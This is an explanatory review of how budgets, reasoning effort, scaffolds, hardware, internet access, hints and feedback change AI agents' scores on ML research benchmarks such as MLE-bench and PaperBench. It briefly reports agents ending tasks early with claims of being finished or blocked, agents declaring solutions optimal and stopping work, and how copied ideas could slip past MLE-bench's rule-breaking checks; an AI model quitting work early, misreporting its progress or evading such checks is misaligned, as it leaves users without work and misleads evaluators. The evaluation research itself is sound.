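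McFadyen and colleagues also used the same runs to compare one long attempt with ten short attempts that split the same budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, and at least one of the ten short attempts succeeded 60.6% of the time. The advantage of short attempts was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget helped only when the total was at least 5 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

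On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, even though the short attempts were scored by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. One long run also did better in the randomised test by Cole and colleagues.

### Longer runs on ML research tasks

ML research tasks often involve hours of training, so a time limit can matter more than a token limit. When Chan and colleagues extended GPT-4o's time on MLE-bench from 24 to 100 hours in 2024, the model gained medals only gradually. It lost some of them because its scaffold, AIDE, did not choose reliably among solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later introduced more reliable validation scores, but extending the time from 24 to 72 hours still added only 1.6 percentile points.

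Newer models also gain only modestly from extra hours. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, GLM 5.2 made independent attempts of up to six hours each at 29 MLE-bench competitions. Doubling the total time from 12 to 24 hours raised the average percentile from 62.6 to 64.2 when the attempt to submit was chosen by validation score. If the best attempt had been picked in hindsight, the increase would have been from 68.0 to 71.0. In a separate test, giving each attempt more than about three hours hardly improved the best result from several attempts, partly because agents often finished well before the limit.

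Some competitions need longer runs. The agent in *ScienceFlow* reached a medal rate of 70.2% on the full MLE-bench in 24 hours, and in some competitions it found its first medal-winning solution only after four hours. That doesn't show how it would have done with a four-hour limit, though, since it might have chosen faster methods.

A scaffold can also make up for a shorter time budget by reusing skills learned on earlier tasks. The one described in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 17 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions (77.3%) with 12 hours per competition, while an agent on the public leaderboard won medals in 75.8% with 24 hours. The agents used different models and hardware, and the 17 medals came from a campaign with several phases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

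The right token limit also depends on the model. Quadrupling the limit for Opus 4.5 made little difference in METR's test of Claude Code. But on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Older models gained less. Comparing models at the same low limit may therefore favour those that gain less from extra tokens.

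The best scaffold can also change at very large budgets. Zhang and colleagues compared their scaffold with three others, all running GPT-5.5, on four long software engineering tasks. Their scaffold trailed the strongest alternative on every task at 175 million tokens but led on every task at 700 million. They ran each scaffold only once per task, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

Better evidence comes from a task of making a program run in fewer processor cycles, which resembles some RE-Bench tasks. All three runs with the paper's scaffold beat all nine runs with other scaffolds. One component of the scaffold, which lets each agent see only its own assignment and work, seemed far less important when tested on a small budget. Removing it added 5 to 11 cycles when agents continued from a saved point for 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles over a full run of 1 billion.

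### Scaling beyond the training budget

Whether extra tokens help may depend on how much compute the developer used for each task during training. Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model to think for up to 100,000 tokens per task. The model might stop improving beyond that length, or it might keep improving as it thinks for up to a million tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls this continued improvement *compute extrapolation*.

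Tillman defines *N*, the boundary where extrapolation begins, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than *N*. This keeps a few unusually long training tasks from determining the boundary. He describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. If performance stops improving at 20 times *N*, the ceiling is 20.

The slope compares actual gains beyond *N* with those that the trend below *N* would predict. Tillman fits a curve *f* to performance below *N*, then finds the value of *p* for which

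performance at compute *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)]

If the fitted curve predicts a gain of 10 points between *N* and 10*N* but the model gains only 4, then *p* is 0.4. A *p* of 1 would mean that extra compute helps as much as the earlier trend predicts.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, gained little from budgets larger than those used in training, and that developers have only begun to master extrapolation to larger budgets in the past year. Earlier work by AISI with Irregular, an AI security company, fits this timing. On cybersecurity tasks, many older models soon stopped improving as the budget grew, but from November 2025 frontier models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

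This doesn't show that the newer models extrapolate, because their developers may have trained them on longer tasks. Outsiders generally don't know how much compute developers spent on each training task, so they can't calculate *N*. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined. That is compatible with extrapolation, because the plateau could lie beyond *N*.

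If a model can't extrapolate, a developer that knows *N* can run safety evaluations up to that budget and expect little improvement beyond it. Otherwise, those evaluations may miss capabilities that appear only at much larger budgets.

### Do agents use their budgets well?

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell how much budget they still need. They let an agent attempt a task, then replayed the log up to each step and asked the model to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

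On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models that solved the most tasks were not consistently the best at estimating how much budget they would need.

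*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) gave models six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning with one shared budget. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used without a limit. It also ran each problem separately at several budgets, then calculated the best way to divide the shared budget among the six.

The calculated division beat the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Some gap was inevitable, because the calculation used data on how often the model solved each problem at each budget. A simpler division, which gave each problem an equal share of the budget, beat three of the six main models with the larger budget and no tools. It also used hindsight, because it counted a problem as solved if any recorded success fitted within that problem's share.

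With the smaller budget, models most often missed solvable problems because they had used too much of it on others, but with the larger budget they more often stopped after making partial progress.

Neither benchmark includes ML research, but agents waste budgets on longer technical tasks too. Zhang and colleagues ran CORAL, a scaffold in which several agents work in parallel, on a GPU kernel task with a budget of 1 billion tokens. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions did no work with tools. Restarting an agent didn't help much because CORAL resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop.

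Letting an agent check its remaining time and hardware use may help on MLE-bench. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, GLM 5.2's medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6% when it lost both the tool that reports this information and the tools for running background jobs. Removing only the background-job tools did no clear harm, so the drop probably came from losing the time and hardware information. But automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered the medal rate to 48.9%, perhaps because they distracted the agent.

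### What does a tenfold budget buy?

MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. If that relationship also holds in reverse, increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute fivefold.

Larger budgets also let agents complete longer tasks. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. Successful agents generally needed more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's post gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these are a less reliable guide than the measured results because they may conflict with the power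 law it also reports, which has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If that exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, 60 times the human time should require at most 60 times the tokens, while the round figures imply roughly 1,000 times.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why inference costs rise. The first is that agents are completing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and the second is that agents are spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human work.

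If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c* / *p*. An agent costs more than a person when this exceeds the person's hourly pay times the hours they would need. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier runs of up to 100 million tokens. If one run in ten succeeded at that price, each success would cost $800, or $40 per hour of expert work. Newer and more expensive models could change this figure a lot.

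Extra tokens can be poor value even when the average cost is still low. On SWE-Bench Pro, increasing the budget by 14 million tokens raised the success rate by 0.27 percentage points. If every run used all the extra tokens, each additional success would take about 5 billion tokens, or about $5,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. That would pay an engineer at $100 an hour for 50 hours. The same calculation for FrontierMath gives about 77 million tokens, or $77, per additional success. Both estimates are upper limits because most runs ended before reaching the cap.

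Runs on ML research tasks can also be expensive to repeat. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one of their long runs at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Hardware adds to the expense. With one GPU per run, running all 75 MLE-bench competitions three times for 24 hours each takes 5,400 GPU-hours, and a tenfold time limit would require up to 54,000.

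## What did reasoning models change?

When Chan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold in 2024, the medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 8.7% to 16.9%, and the share of attempts that produced a valid submission rose from 54.9% to 82.8%. If o1-preview's valid submissions had earned medals only as often as GPT-4o's, its medal rate would have been about 13%, so roughly half of the gain came from more valid submissions and the rest from better solutions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best MLE-bench score had reached 64% by February 2026, but scaffolds also improved over that period.

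Reasoning training may not explain the whole 2024 gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Only o1-preview was a reasoning model, but the two may also differ in size and training data, which OpenAI has not published, and either difference could have affected the score. Other differences between models can matter, since Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.0% in AIDE and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.6%, though neither had reasoning training. Chan and colleagues also fixed the time limit but not the number of tokens, so o1-preview could use extra tokens for its chains of thought. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a developer would have to give it to only one of two copies of a model and test both with the same inference budget.

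Lupidi and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b also did better on AIRS-Bench, both in tree search and with only one attempt at writing a solution. This comparison has the same weakness, since the models differ in other ways. But it suggests that the advantage of reasoning models doesn't depend on a scaffold that lets them make repeated attempts.

### How planning and checking moved into the model

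To train a reasoning model, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model reaches the right answer more often when it compares two approaches, checks an intermediate result or abandons an approach that isn't working, it will learn to do these things more, so nobody has to write out examples of good planning.

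Scaffolds for earlier models had to prompt for much of this work, as AIDE does with its Draft and Debug operators. If an older model wrote a training script that attached labels to the wrong photographs, it might notice the mistake only after the scaffold had run the script and returned a terrible validation score. A reasoning model might catch the mistake while thinking through the script, before running it. The scaffold still has to run the code, store the files and enforce the time limit.

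*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) gives some evidence of this shift. It sorts agents' reasoning and visible output into eight kinds of work, including planning, interpreting information and verifying results. When reasoning effort went from none to low, the share of visible output devoted to interpreting information fell on all five sets of tasks. The model was probably doing more of that work in its chain of thought.

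An old scaffold can therefore be a poor fit for a reasoning model. If it prompts for a plan before every action, the model may repeat work it has already done. If it discards the model's reasoning between actions, as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness does, the model has to start reasoning again.

A model that has learned to solve problems in one long response may also try to complete a research project that way, even when the project needs hundreds of actions. AIDE largely avoids this problem because it has the model write one complete program per call and controls whether the run continues. A reasoning model can do much worse in a scaffold that lets the model choose whether to continue.

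### PaperBench and the models that stopped early

The clearest example is PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers. In 2025, Starace and colleagues first used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. It gives the model tools for running commands and Python code, browsing the web and reading long files, and runs until the model ends the task or 12 hours pass. They ran each model three times on each of the 20 papers.

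Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored highest, at 21.0%. The reasoning models o1, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 13.2%, 6.0% and 2.6%, and GPT-4o scored 4.1%. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. In preliminary runs, reasoning models such as o1 were especially likely to attempt the whole task in one huge message containing several pieces of code.

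Starace and colleagues had already tried to discourage models from stopping early by renaming the submission tool "end task". Most still stopped early, and the usual stated reason was that their instructions asked for only a partial replication.

The second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removes the tool for ending the task, so the agent has to work for the full 12 hours. It also prompts the model at every call to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for the rubric's three kinds of requirement.

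| Model | Scaffold | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| o1 | BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1 | IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1 | IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
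| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.8 points higher than o1 with BasicAgent and 8.3 points lower with IterativeAgent. The standard errors of the overall scores are all below one point, so the reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance.

IterativeAgent stopped models from ending the task early and also told them to take one step at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely stopped early, so the first change could help it little, and the second may have hurt it. Starace and colleagues think the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have beaten o1 if they had stopped it from ending the task early without changing the other prompts, but they didn't test this.

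o1 scored higher with IterativeAgent only because it wrote more of the required code. Its execution score did not improve, and its results score stayed at zero. The scripts that agents submitted to reproduce a paper's results ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours.

Tripling o1's time limit to 36 hours raised its overall score by 1.6 points. On the four papers that human experts also attempted, o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. The longer runs did not improve o1's code score, but its results score rose from zero to 1.4%. The extra time may have helped o1 run its code, even though it had stopped making progress on writing it.

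Scores on the full benchmark for newer models are hard to find, perhaps because of the cost. Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 once on all 20 papers cost $8,000 in API fees, plus $66 per paper for grading. They also offer a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code, without running it. On this version, o1 scored 43.4% with IterativeAgent. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48 across papers, so a Code-Dev score only weakly predicts a score on the full benchmark.

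More recent models still seem to need prompting to keep working. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on Code-Dev, using a scaffold that followed the IterativeAgent design because agents tend to stop early. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the scaffold instructed it to take the next step and told it that it had plenty of time left.

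Scores from this set-up are not comparable with o1's 43.4%, because GPT-4o-mini graded them. When Starace and colleagues tested graders on code requirements, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the o3-mini grader they used for o1 and 0.45 for random grading.

Newer models also differ in how much they depend on the scaffold, at least outside ML research. *PLE* (2026) tested models on 85 physical engineering tasks in seven scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged only from 47.3% to 50.6%, while Gemini 4 Argon's ranged from 31.1% to 43.2%.

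### Does more reasoning effort raise the score?

Evaluators can change a model's reasoning effort without changing the model, which avoids the main problem with comparing GPT-4o and o1-preview. Comparing scores across effort settings shows whether more thinking helps a model that has learned to reason. It doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training at every setting.

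*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an ML research task. Each agent starts with a small language model that has had only its initial training, and tries to improve its score on one benchmark using one H100 GPU. The task uses four such models and seven benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and calling software functions. Using the Codex CLI scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13.8% at medium effort and 17.8% at high effort.

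The four-point gain is only moderate evidence that higher effort helped. Rank and colleagues ran each setting three times, and the gain is just under two standard errors. Under the benchmark's weighting, more than half of it comes from function calling, where scores varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 38 points at high effort. The score on the medical benchmark fell slightly.

Scaffold choice seems to have mattered more than effort on the same test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI but 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% that the small models scored with no further training. The OpenCode score comes from a single run.

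On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce results from a paper's existing code, Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at four levels of effort. It solved 36 of the 39 tasks at low effort, 37 at medium, and 38 at both high and extra high. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, it solved 16, 17, 17 and 19 at the same four levels. Across both sets, failures fell from six at low effort to one at extra high. The trend is consistent, but a few lucky runs could produce it, and most tasks were too easy to show any benefit from more thinking.

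Switching to another model may also be more cost-effective than raising the effort setting. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort solved 38 of the 39 main tasks, the same number as GPT-5.4 at high effort, and cost about 60% less.

Some experiments have found no clear gain from higher effort. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two coding agents that consider candidate models for a task and submit code. As effort rose from low to maximum, the median length of the agents' scripts grew from 165 lines for one and 127 for the other to about 260 for both. The agents also reported considering more candidate models. Performance improved on only some measures, and using more tokens did not reliably improve results.

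Higher effort can also make an agent fail tasks that it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, on a set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five more tasks at extra high effort but failed eight that it had solved at high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Another model, Inkling, solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. An evaluator who tests only the highest setting may therefore miss some of what a model can do.

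In *Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse-engineering software, Opus's success rate fell from 51.7% at low effort to 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra high. Those percentages would fit a set of 29 challenges, in which case Opus solved one fewer at each step. The other two agents did worse at medium effort than at their baseline setting and best at the highest. These results don't support the assumption that the highest setting is always the best, though with so few challenges the patterns could be mostly noise.

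### Thinking longer or taking more steps

An agent can get only so far in ML research by thinking alone. It can often work out from the code why two arrays have incompatible shapes, but it usually has to train an image classifier to find out whether a lower learning rate will improve it by one point or make it worse.

An example from PostTrainBench shows how thinking and acting depend on each other. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a small model's ability to write Python functions. It started training the model on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the command timed out with training 38% complete and an estimated nine hours left. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the small model reached 28.7% accuracy. After a further run on up to 30,000 examples, it reached 37.3%.

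More thought at the start could have prevented the lost hours, but only if the agent had first run the training for a few minutes to measure its speed. It could then have calculated that the full run would not finish in time.

Higher effort seems to help agents make better use of this kind of feedback. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, agents at higher effort can devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they already know, and more to finding and interpreting information, verifying results and recovering from errors.

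This also means an effort setting changes more than the length of each thought. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 earned full marks on two software tasks at every level of effort, but the number of turns it took varied. On a business software task, it took 9 turns at low effort and 20 at high, and the cost rose from $1.00 to $2.71. On a geometry program, the number of turns fell from 65 to 46, while the average time per turn rose from 22 to 42 seconds.

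On a test with a time limit, those extra seconds leave less time for running experiments. The loss is trivial if each experiment takes an hour, but it could matter if experiments take a few seconds and the agent needs hundreds of them. To find the best balance, an evaluator would have to fix the total budget and vary how much of it the agent spends on thinking. In the effort experiments, the number of steps, the tokens and the cost all changed together, so the results can't show whether an agent would have done better with less thought and more experiments.

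## How do hardware, internet access, hints and feedback change the score?

An agent's hardware also affects how many experiments it can run, and how well it chooses them depends on what it can read and how it finds out whether a change helped. Evaluators decide all of this when they set up the test environment, and their choices can change what the test measures as well as the score. For example, if the instructions include a winning idea, the agent can implement it without having to think of it first.

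### Hardware

Better hardware can raise a score by letting an agent run more experiments in the same time, or train models that would otherwise be too large or too slow. In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested this on MLE-bench by running GPT-4o in AIDE on three machines that differed only in their number of A10 GPUs. The medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two.

The standard errors are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points for zero, one and two GPUs. The score with one GPU was 0.4 points lower than with none, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.1, so a true benefit of more than about two points is unlikely. The score with two GPUs was 1.5 points higher than with one, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.1, so the true gain could plausibly be zero or five points.

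The second GPU probably did nothing. Chan and colleagues read several of the logs and found no attempt to use it. More surprisingly, the first GPU did not help either. GPT-4o won medals in only about one attempt in eleven, and those medals may have come mostly from competitions where a small model is good enough. The machine without a GPU was also powerful, with 36 virtual processors and 440 GB of memory. Agents rarely considered how long their code would take to run, so they were unlikely to plan well around a faster machine.

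This result is better evidence of how GPT-4o uses GPUs than of how much GPUs can help agents in general. An agent that knows how to split training across several GPUs could gain a lot from them, and some tasks are nearly impossible without a GPU. On PostTrainBench, for example, an agent has to train a language model within ten hours.

Later entries on MLE-bench often use different machines. *ScienceFlow* reports results from runs with up to two GPUs, 16 to 32 logical processor cores and 256 GB of memory. The original set-up had one GPU, but more processor cores and memory. The net effect of these differences on *ScienceFlow*'s medal rate is unknown and could vary between competitions.

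FrontierML, a more recent benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, deliberately varies the resources agents get. It has 21 long tasks in six areas. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose Monitoring Gaps* (2026), each agent gets 12 hours on a machine with ordinary processors and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data, computing power from outside providers and the use of other models.

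EconoTimes reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 45.4 with a $10 wallet to 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. Both gains work out at roughly 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, so there is no sign of a plateau at $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained much less, going from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 19.9 points to 29.2, and an evaluator who tested only the $10 wallet would have underestimated the gap at larger budgets.

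EconoTimes gives neither error bars nor the number of runs, so Kimi's four-point gain could be partly luck. The wallet pays for both compute and data, so the scores don't show how much hardware helped apart from better training data. Agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained components to an existing one in only 28% of runs, so extra training on rented hardware can't explain all of the gains.

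Giving an agent a spending budget makes a test more like real research than giving it a fixed machine, because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth paying for. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment that charges agents for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The agent can check its balance at any time, and the environment stops a training run when the money runs out. An evaluator can change the total budget and keep everything else the same, which would isolate the effect of resources better than comparing entries that ran on different machines.

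### Internet access

Internet access can legitimately help an agent by letting it read the documentation for a software library that changed after the model's training, find papers on the problem, or download a pretrained model. In the dog-breed competition, fine-tuning a downloaded image network would probably work far better than training a new one on about 9,000 photographs.

Internet access can also let an agent find existing solutions. Chan and colleagues note that solutions to the MLE-bench competitions are often available on Kaggle or the code-sharing site GitHub, and they forbid agents from viewing them. They provide two tools to enforce the rules. One uses GPT-4o to check the agent's log for rule-breaking, such as access to unauthorised resources or calls to another language model for help. The other compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition.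 If the similarity to any of them exceeds 60%, the evaluator disqualifies the attempt and reviews it.

The similarity check is good at finding copied code but much worse at finding copied ideas. An agent could read that the winning team combined two particular image networks, write its own code to do the same and stay well below 60% similarity. Only the log check could catch this, and only if it recognised the page the agent had visited.

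PaperBench lets agents browse the web, except for a list of blocked sites for each paper, because replicating a paper can involve looking up methods and software. The list includes the paper's original code repository, since an agent that downloaded that code would skip most of the work the test is meant to measure.

Such a list makes PaperBench less like ordinary research, where someone building on a paper would normally start with its published code, but it makes sense because PaperBench tests whether an agent can work from the paper alone. The list can also cover only the sources the evaluator knows about. It may miss replications posted later, and a copy of the code on an unlisted site would help the agent as much as the original.

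Another approach is to give agents selected material. In November 2026, the startup Synthetic Sciences presented a benchmark called FrontierML, which is unrelated to the Induction Labs benchmark of the same name. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents in the Synthetic Sciences benchmark work in a virtual laboratory with H100 GPUs and collections of papers and datasets from arXiv and Hugging Face. The collections provide some of what the web offers, and the risk that an agent finds an answer depends on what they contain.

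A model without internet access can still use what it learned from the web during training. MLE-bench forbids agents from writing predictions directly into the submission file, partly because a model might have memorized the labels. MLRC-Bench reduces this risk by using recent competitions from academic conferences, where the winning teams usually publish a report but may not publish their code.

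To measure how much internet access changes the score, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Published scores are a poor substitute, because a scaffold that searches the web, such as MLE-STAR, differs from other scaffolds in more than web search. The effect probably varies a lot between tasks. Access could make almost no difference when an agent only needs to tune a familiar classifier, but it could be decisive if someone has posted the winning code online.

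### Hints

Hints can help separate two abilities that most ML research tests combine, coming up with a good idea and making it work. If an agent fails without a hint but succeeds with one, it was probably missing the idea. If it fails even with a detailed hint, the problem is more likely the implementation.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the shortest possible time. Each new record builds on the one before, and the benchmark turns 19 of these records into tasks. An agent receives the training script behind the previous record and tries to match the next improvement. It gets either no hint or a description of the improvement in one of three formats, which range from pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language)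 to text resembling a short paper.

One can measure success by how much of the human speed-up the agent recovers:

share recovered = (*t*(old) − *t*(agent)) / (*t*(old) − *t*(new))

where *t* is the training time of the old record, the agent's script and the new record. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's script takes 9.5, the agent has recovered a quarter of the speed-up.

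In June 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that recent reasoning models in leading scaffolds struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints, which suggests that the agents needed more than ideas. The improvements range from new algorithms to changes that make better use of a particular GPU, so an agent may understand the description and still write code that runs slowly or trains badly. Newer models may be much better at this kind of programming.

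*MLRC-Bench* gave GPT-4o hints on seven open research problems. Some hints were ideas from leading papers and top contestants' reports, and others came from an AI system that reads the literature and proposes ideas using OpenAI's o1. In the table, 0 is the score of the baseline method supplied with the task and 100 is the score of the best human solution, so a negative score means the agent's method did worse than the baseline.

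| Task | No extra idea | Human idea | AI-generated idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rainfall from satellite data | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Make an image model forget some of its training data | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Recover the hidden triggers in a tampered language model | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Recommend a shopper's next product | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Merge several language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
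| Locate actions in video | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Learn new image classes from a few examples | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Human ideas seem to have lowered the average score slightly, but only because of the rainfall task. Without it, the averages would be −1.6 with no extra idea, 2.1 with a human idea and 1.7 with an AI-generated one. Leaving out the forgetting task instead would make both kinds of idea look harmful. Seven tasks with such uneven scores are too few to tell whether hints help in general. However, a good idea did not guarantee that GPT-4o would succeed, which is consistent with the speedrun results.

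Starter code is another kind of help, although tables of results rarely treat it as a hint. *FML-bench* criticises benchmarks, including MLE-bench, that supply raw data but no baseline code, because this makes it hard to assess agents systematically. An agent on MLE-bench may fail because it couldn't load the data or save a valid file, even if it had a good idea for the classifier. An agent given a working baseline could always submit that, so fewer runs would end with nothing to grade.

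Working from existing code is usually closer to real research, since researchers rarely start from scratch. It can also narrow what the agent tries. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four recent agents started each of 25 scientific tasks with a working reproduction of a published method. They mostly used the same general ML techniques and rarely tried anything specific to the scientific problem. The study didn't test the agents without the baseline code, so they might have behaved the same way without it.

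### Feedback

An agent that can see its score while it works can keep the changes that improve it. ML research tests differ widely in how much of this feedback they provide.

RE-Bench's visible scoring function is realistic for a task such as speeding up a GPU kernel, because an engineer can time the kernel too. It would be much less realistic for a classifier meant for new photographs, because an engineer wouldn't have labels for photographs that haven't been taken yet. Agents can also exploit a visible scorer, which a later section covers.

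MLE-bench agents got less feedback than the human contestants had. Kaggle often lets people make up to five submissions a day and tells them how each one scored on part of the test data. Chan and colleagues gave the agents only a format checker, which they could use without limit, so the agents had to rely on their own validation scores. Agents didn't always use the checker, even though their prompts encouraged them to, and many submissions were invalid.

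Seeing scores during the contest helps people less than it might seem, because they can tune their solutions too closely to those scores. For this reason, Chan and colleagues award medals using Kaggle's private leaderboard, which ranks contestants by scores they couldn't see during the contest. Agents also have an advantage in many older competitions, because they can use technology that didn't exist when people competed.

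PaperBench agents get no score before they submit their work, but they can compare their results with those in the paper. Agents on the Synthetic Sciences version of FrontierML have even less guidance. Radar Digital reports that they must devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them before a hidden evaluation scores the final model or method. Synthetic Sciences considers this a fundamental part of empirical research, and a visible scorer removes the need for it.

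Some newer tests restrict feedback. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives agents five hours per task and lets them score a limited number of submissions on development workloads. The limit is 100 submissions on three of its database tasks but only 8 on LeJEPA, one of its ML tasks. A separate, hidden evaluation determines the final result.

With a strict limit, an agent is less likely to mistake noise in the visible scores for progress, but it also has fewer chances to find a real improvement.

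There is little direct evidence on how many points feedback adds in ML research. In the AISI study, oracle feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam but little on some other tests. None of these tests involved ML research. As a rougher indication, Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final program by its hidden test score would have raised medal rates on MLE-bench Lite by 9 to 13 points. An agent that saw this score throughout the search could gain more, because it would also know which programs to improve.

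Agents may also differ in how well they use feedback. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, agents work towards a validation score for 24 hours and are then graded on a hidden test. The company argues that tests with one or a few attempts can miss an agent that starts badly but learns more from its results and eventually overtakes the others. The top-ranked agent in *AutoResearchExam* changes depending on how much of the 24 hours is counted.

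### Open research problems

Agents can do badly on open research problems even with a lot of help. *MLRC-Bench* gives them a working baseline, tools for running it with a single command, and a development set for scoring their methods as they work. The evaluator then runs the version with the best development score on the hidden test. The best agent in the 2025 study used Google's gemini-exp-1206 model in the MLAB scaffold and closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best human solution.

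On most *MLRC-Bench* tasks, an agent had five hours, up to 50 steps and one GPU with 16 or 48 GB of memory. On five of the seven tasks, the method it developed had to run within half an hour. The benchmark sets these limits, as a real competition might, so that agents can't win simply by using more compute. But 50 steps leave little room for an agent to try an idea, find out why it failed and start again. The reported scores come from the best of eight attempts, so a typical attempt probably did worse.

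ResearchGym, a benchmark from February 2026, takes its problems from published papers. Agents get each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baseline methods, but not its proposed method. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baseline in one of 15 runs.

The difficulty of the problems may not be the only reason for that low rate. On DeltaML-Bench, where agents also try to beat published results, a change of scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate. The tasks are different, but this suggests that one agent's result on ResearchGym may not be GPT-5's limit. The ResearchGym rate is also based on one success in 15 runs, so a second success would have doubled it.

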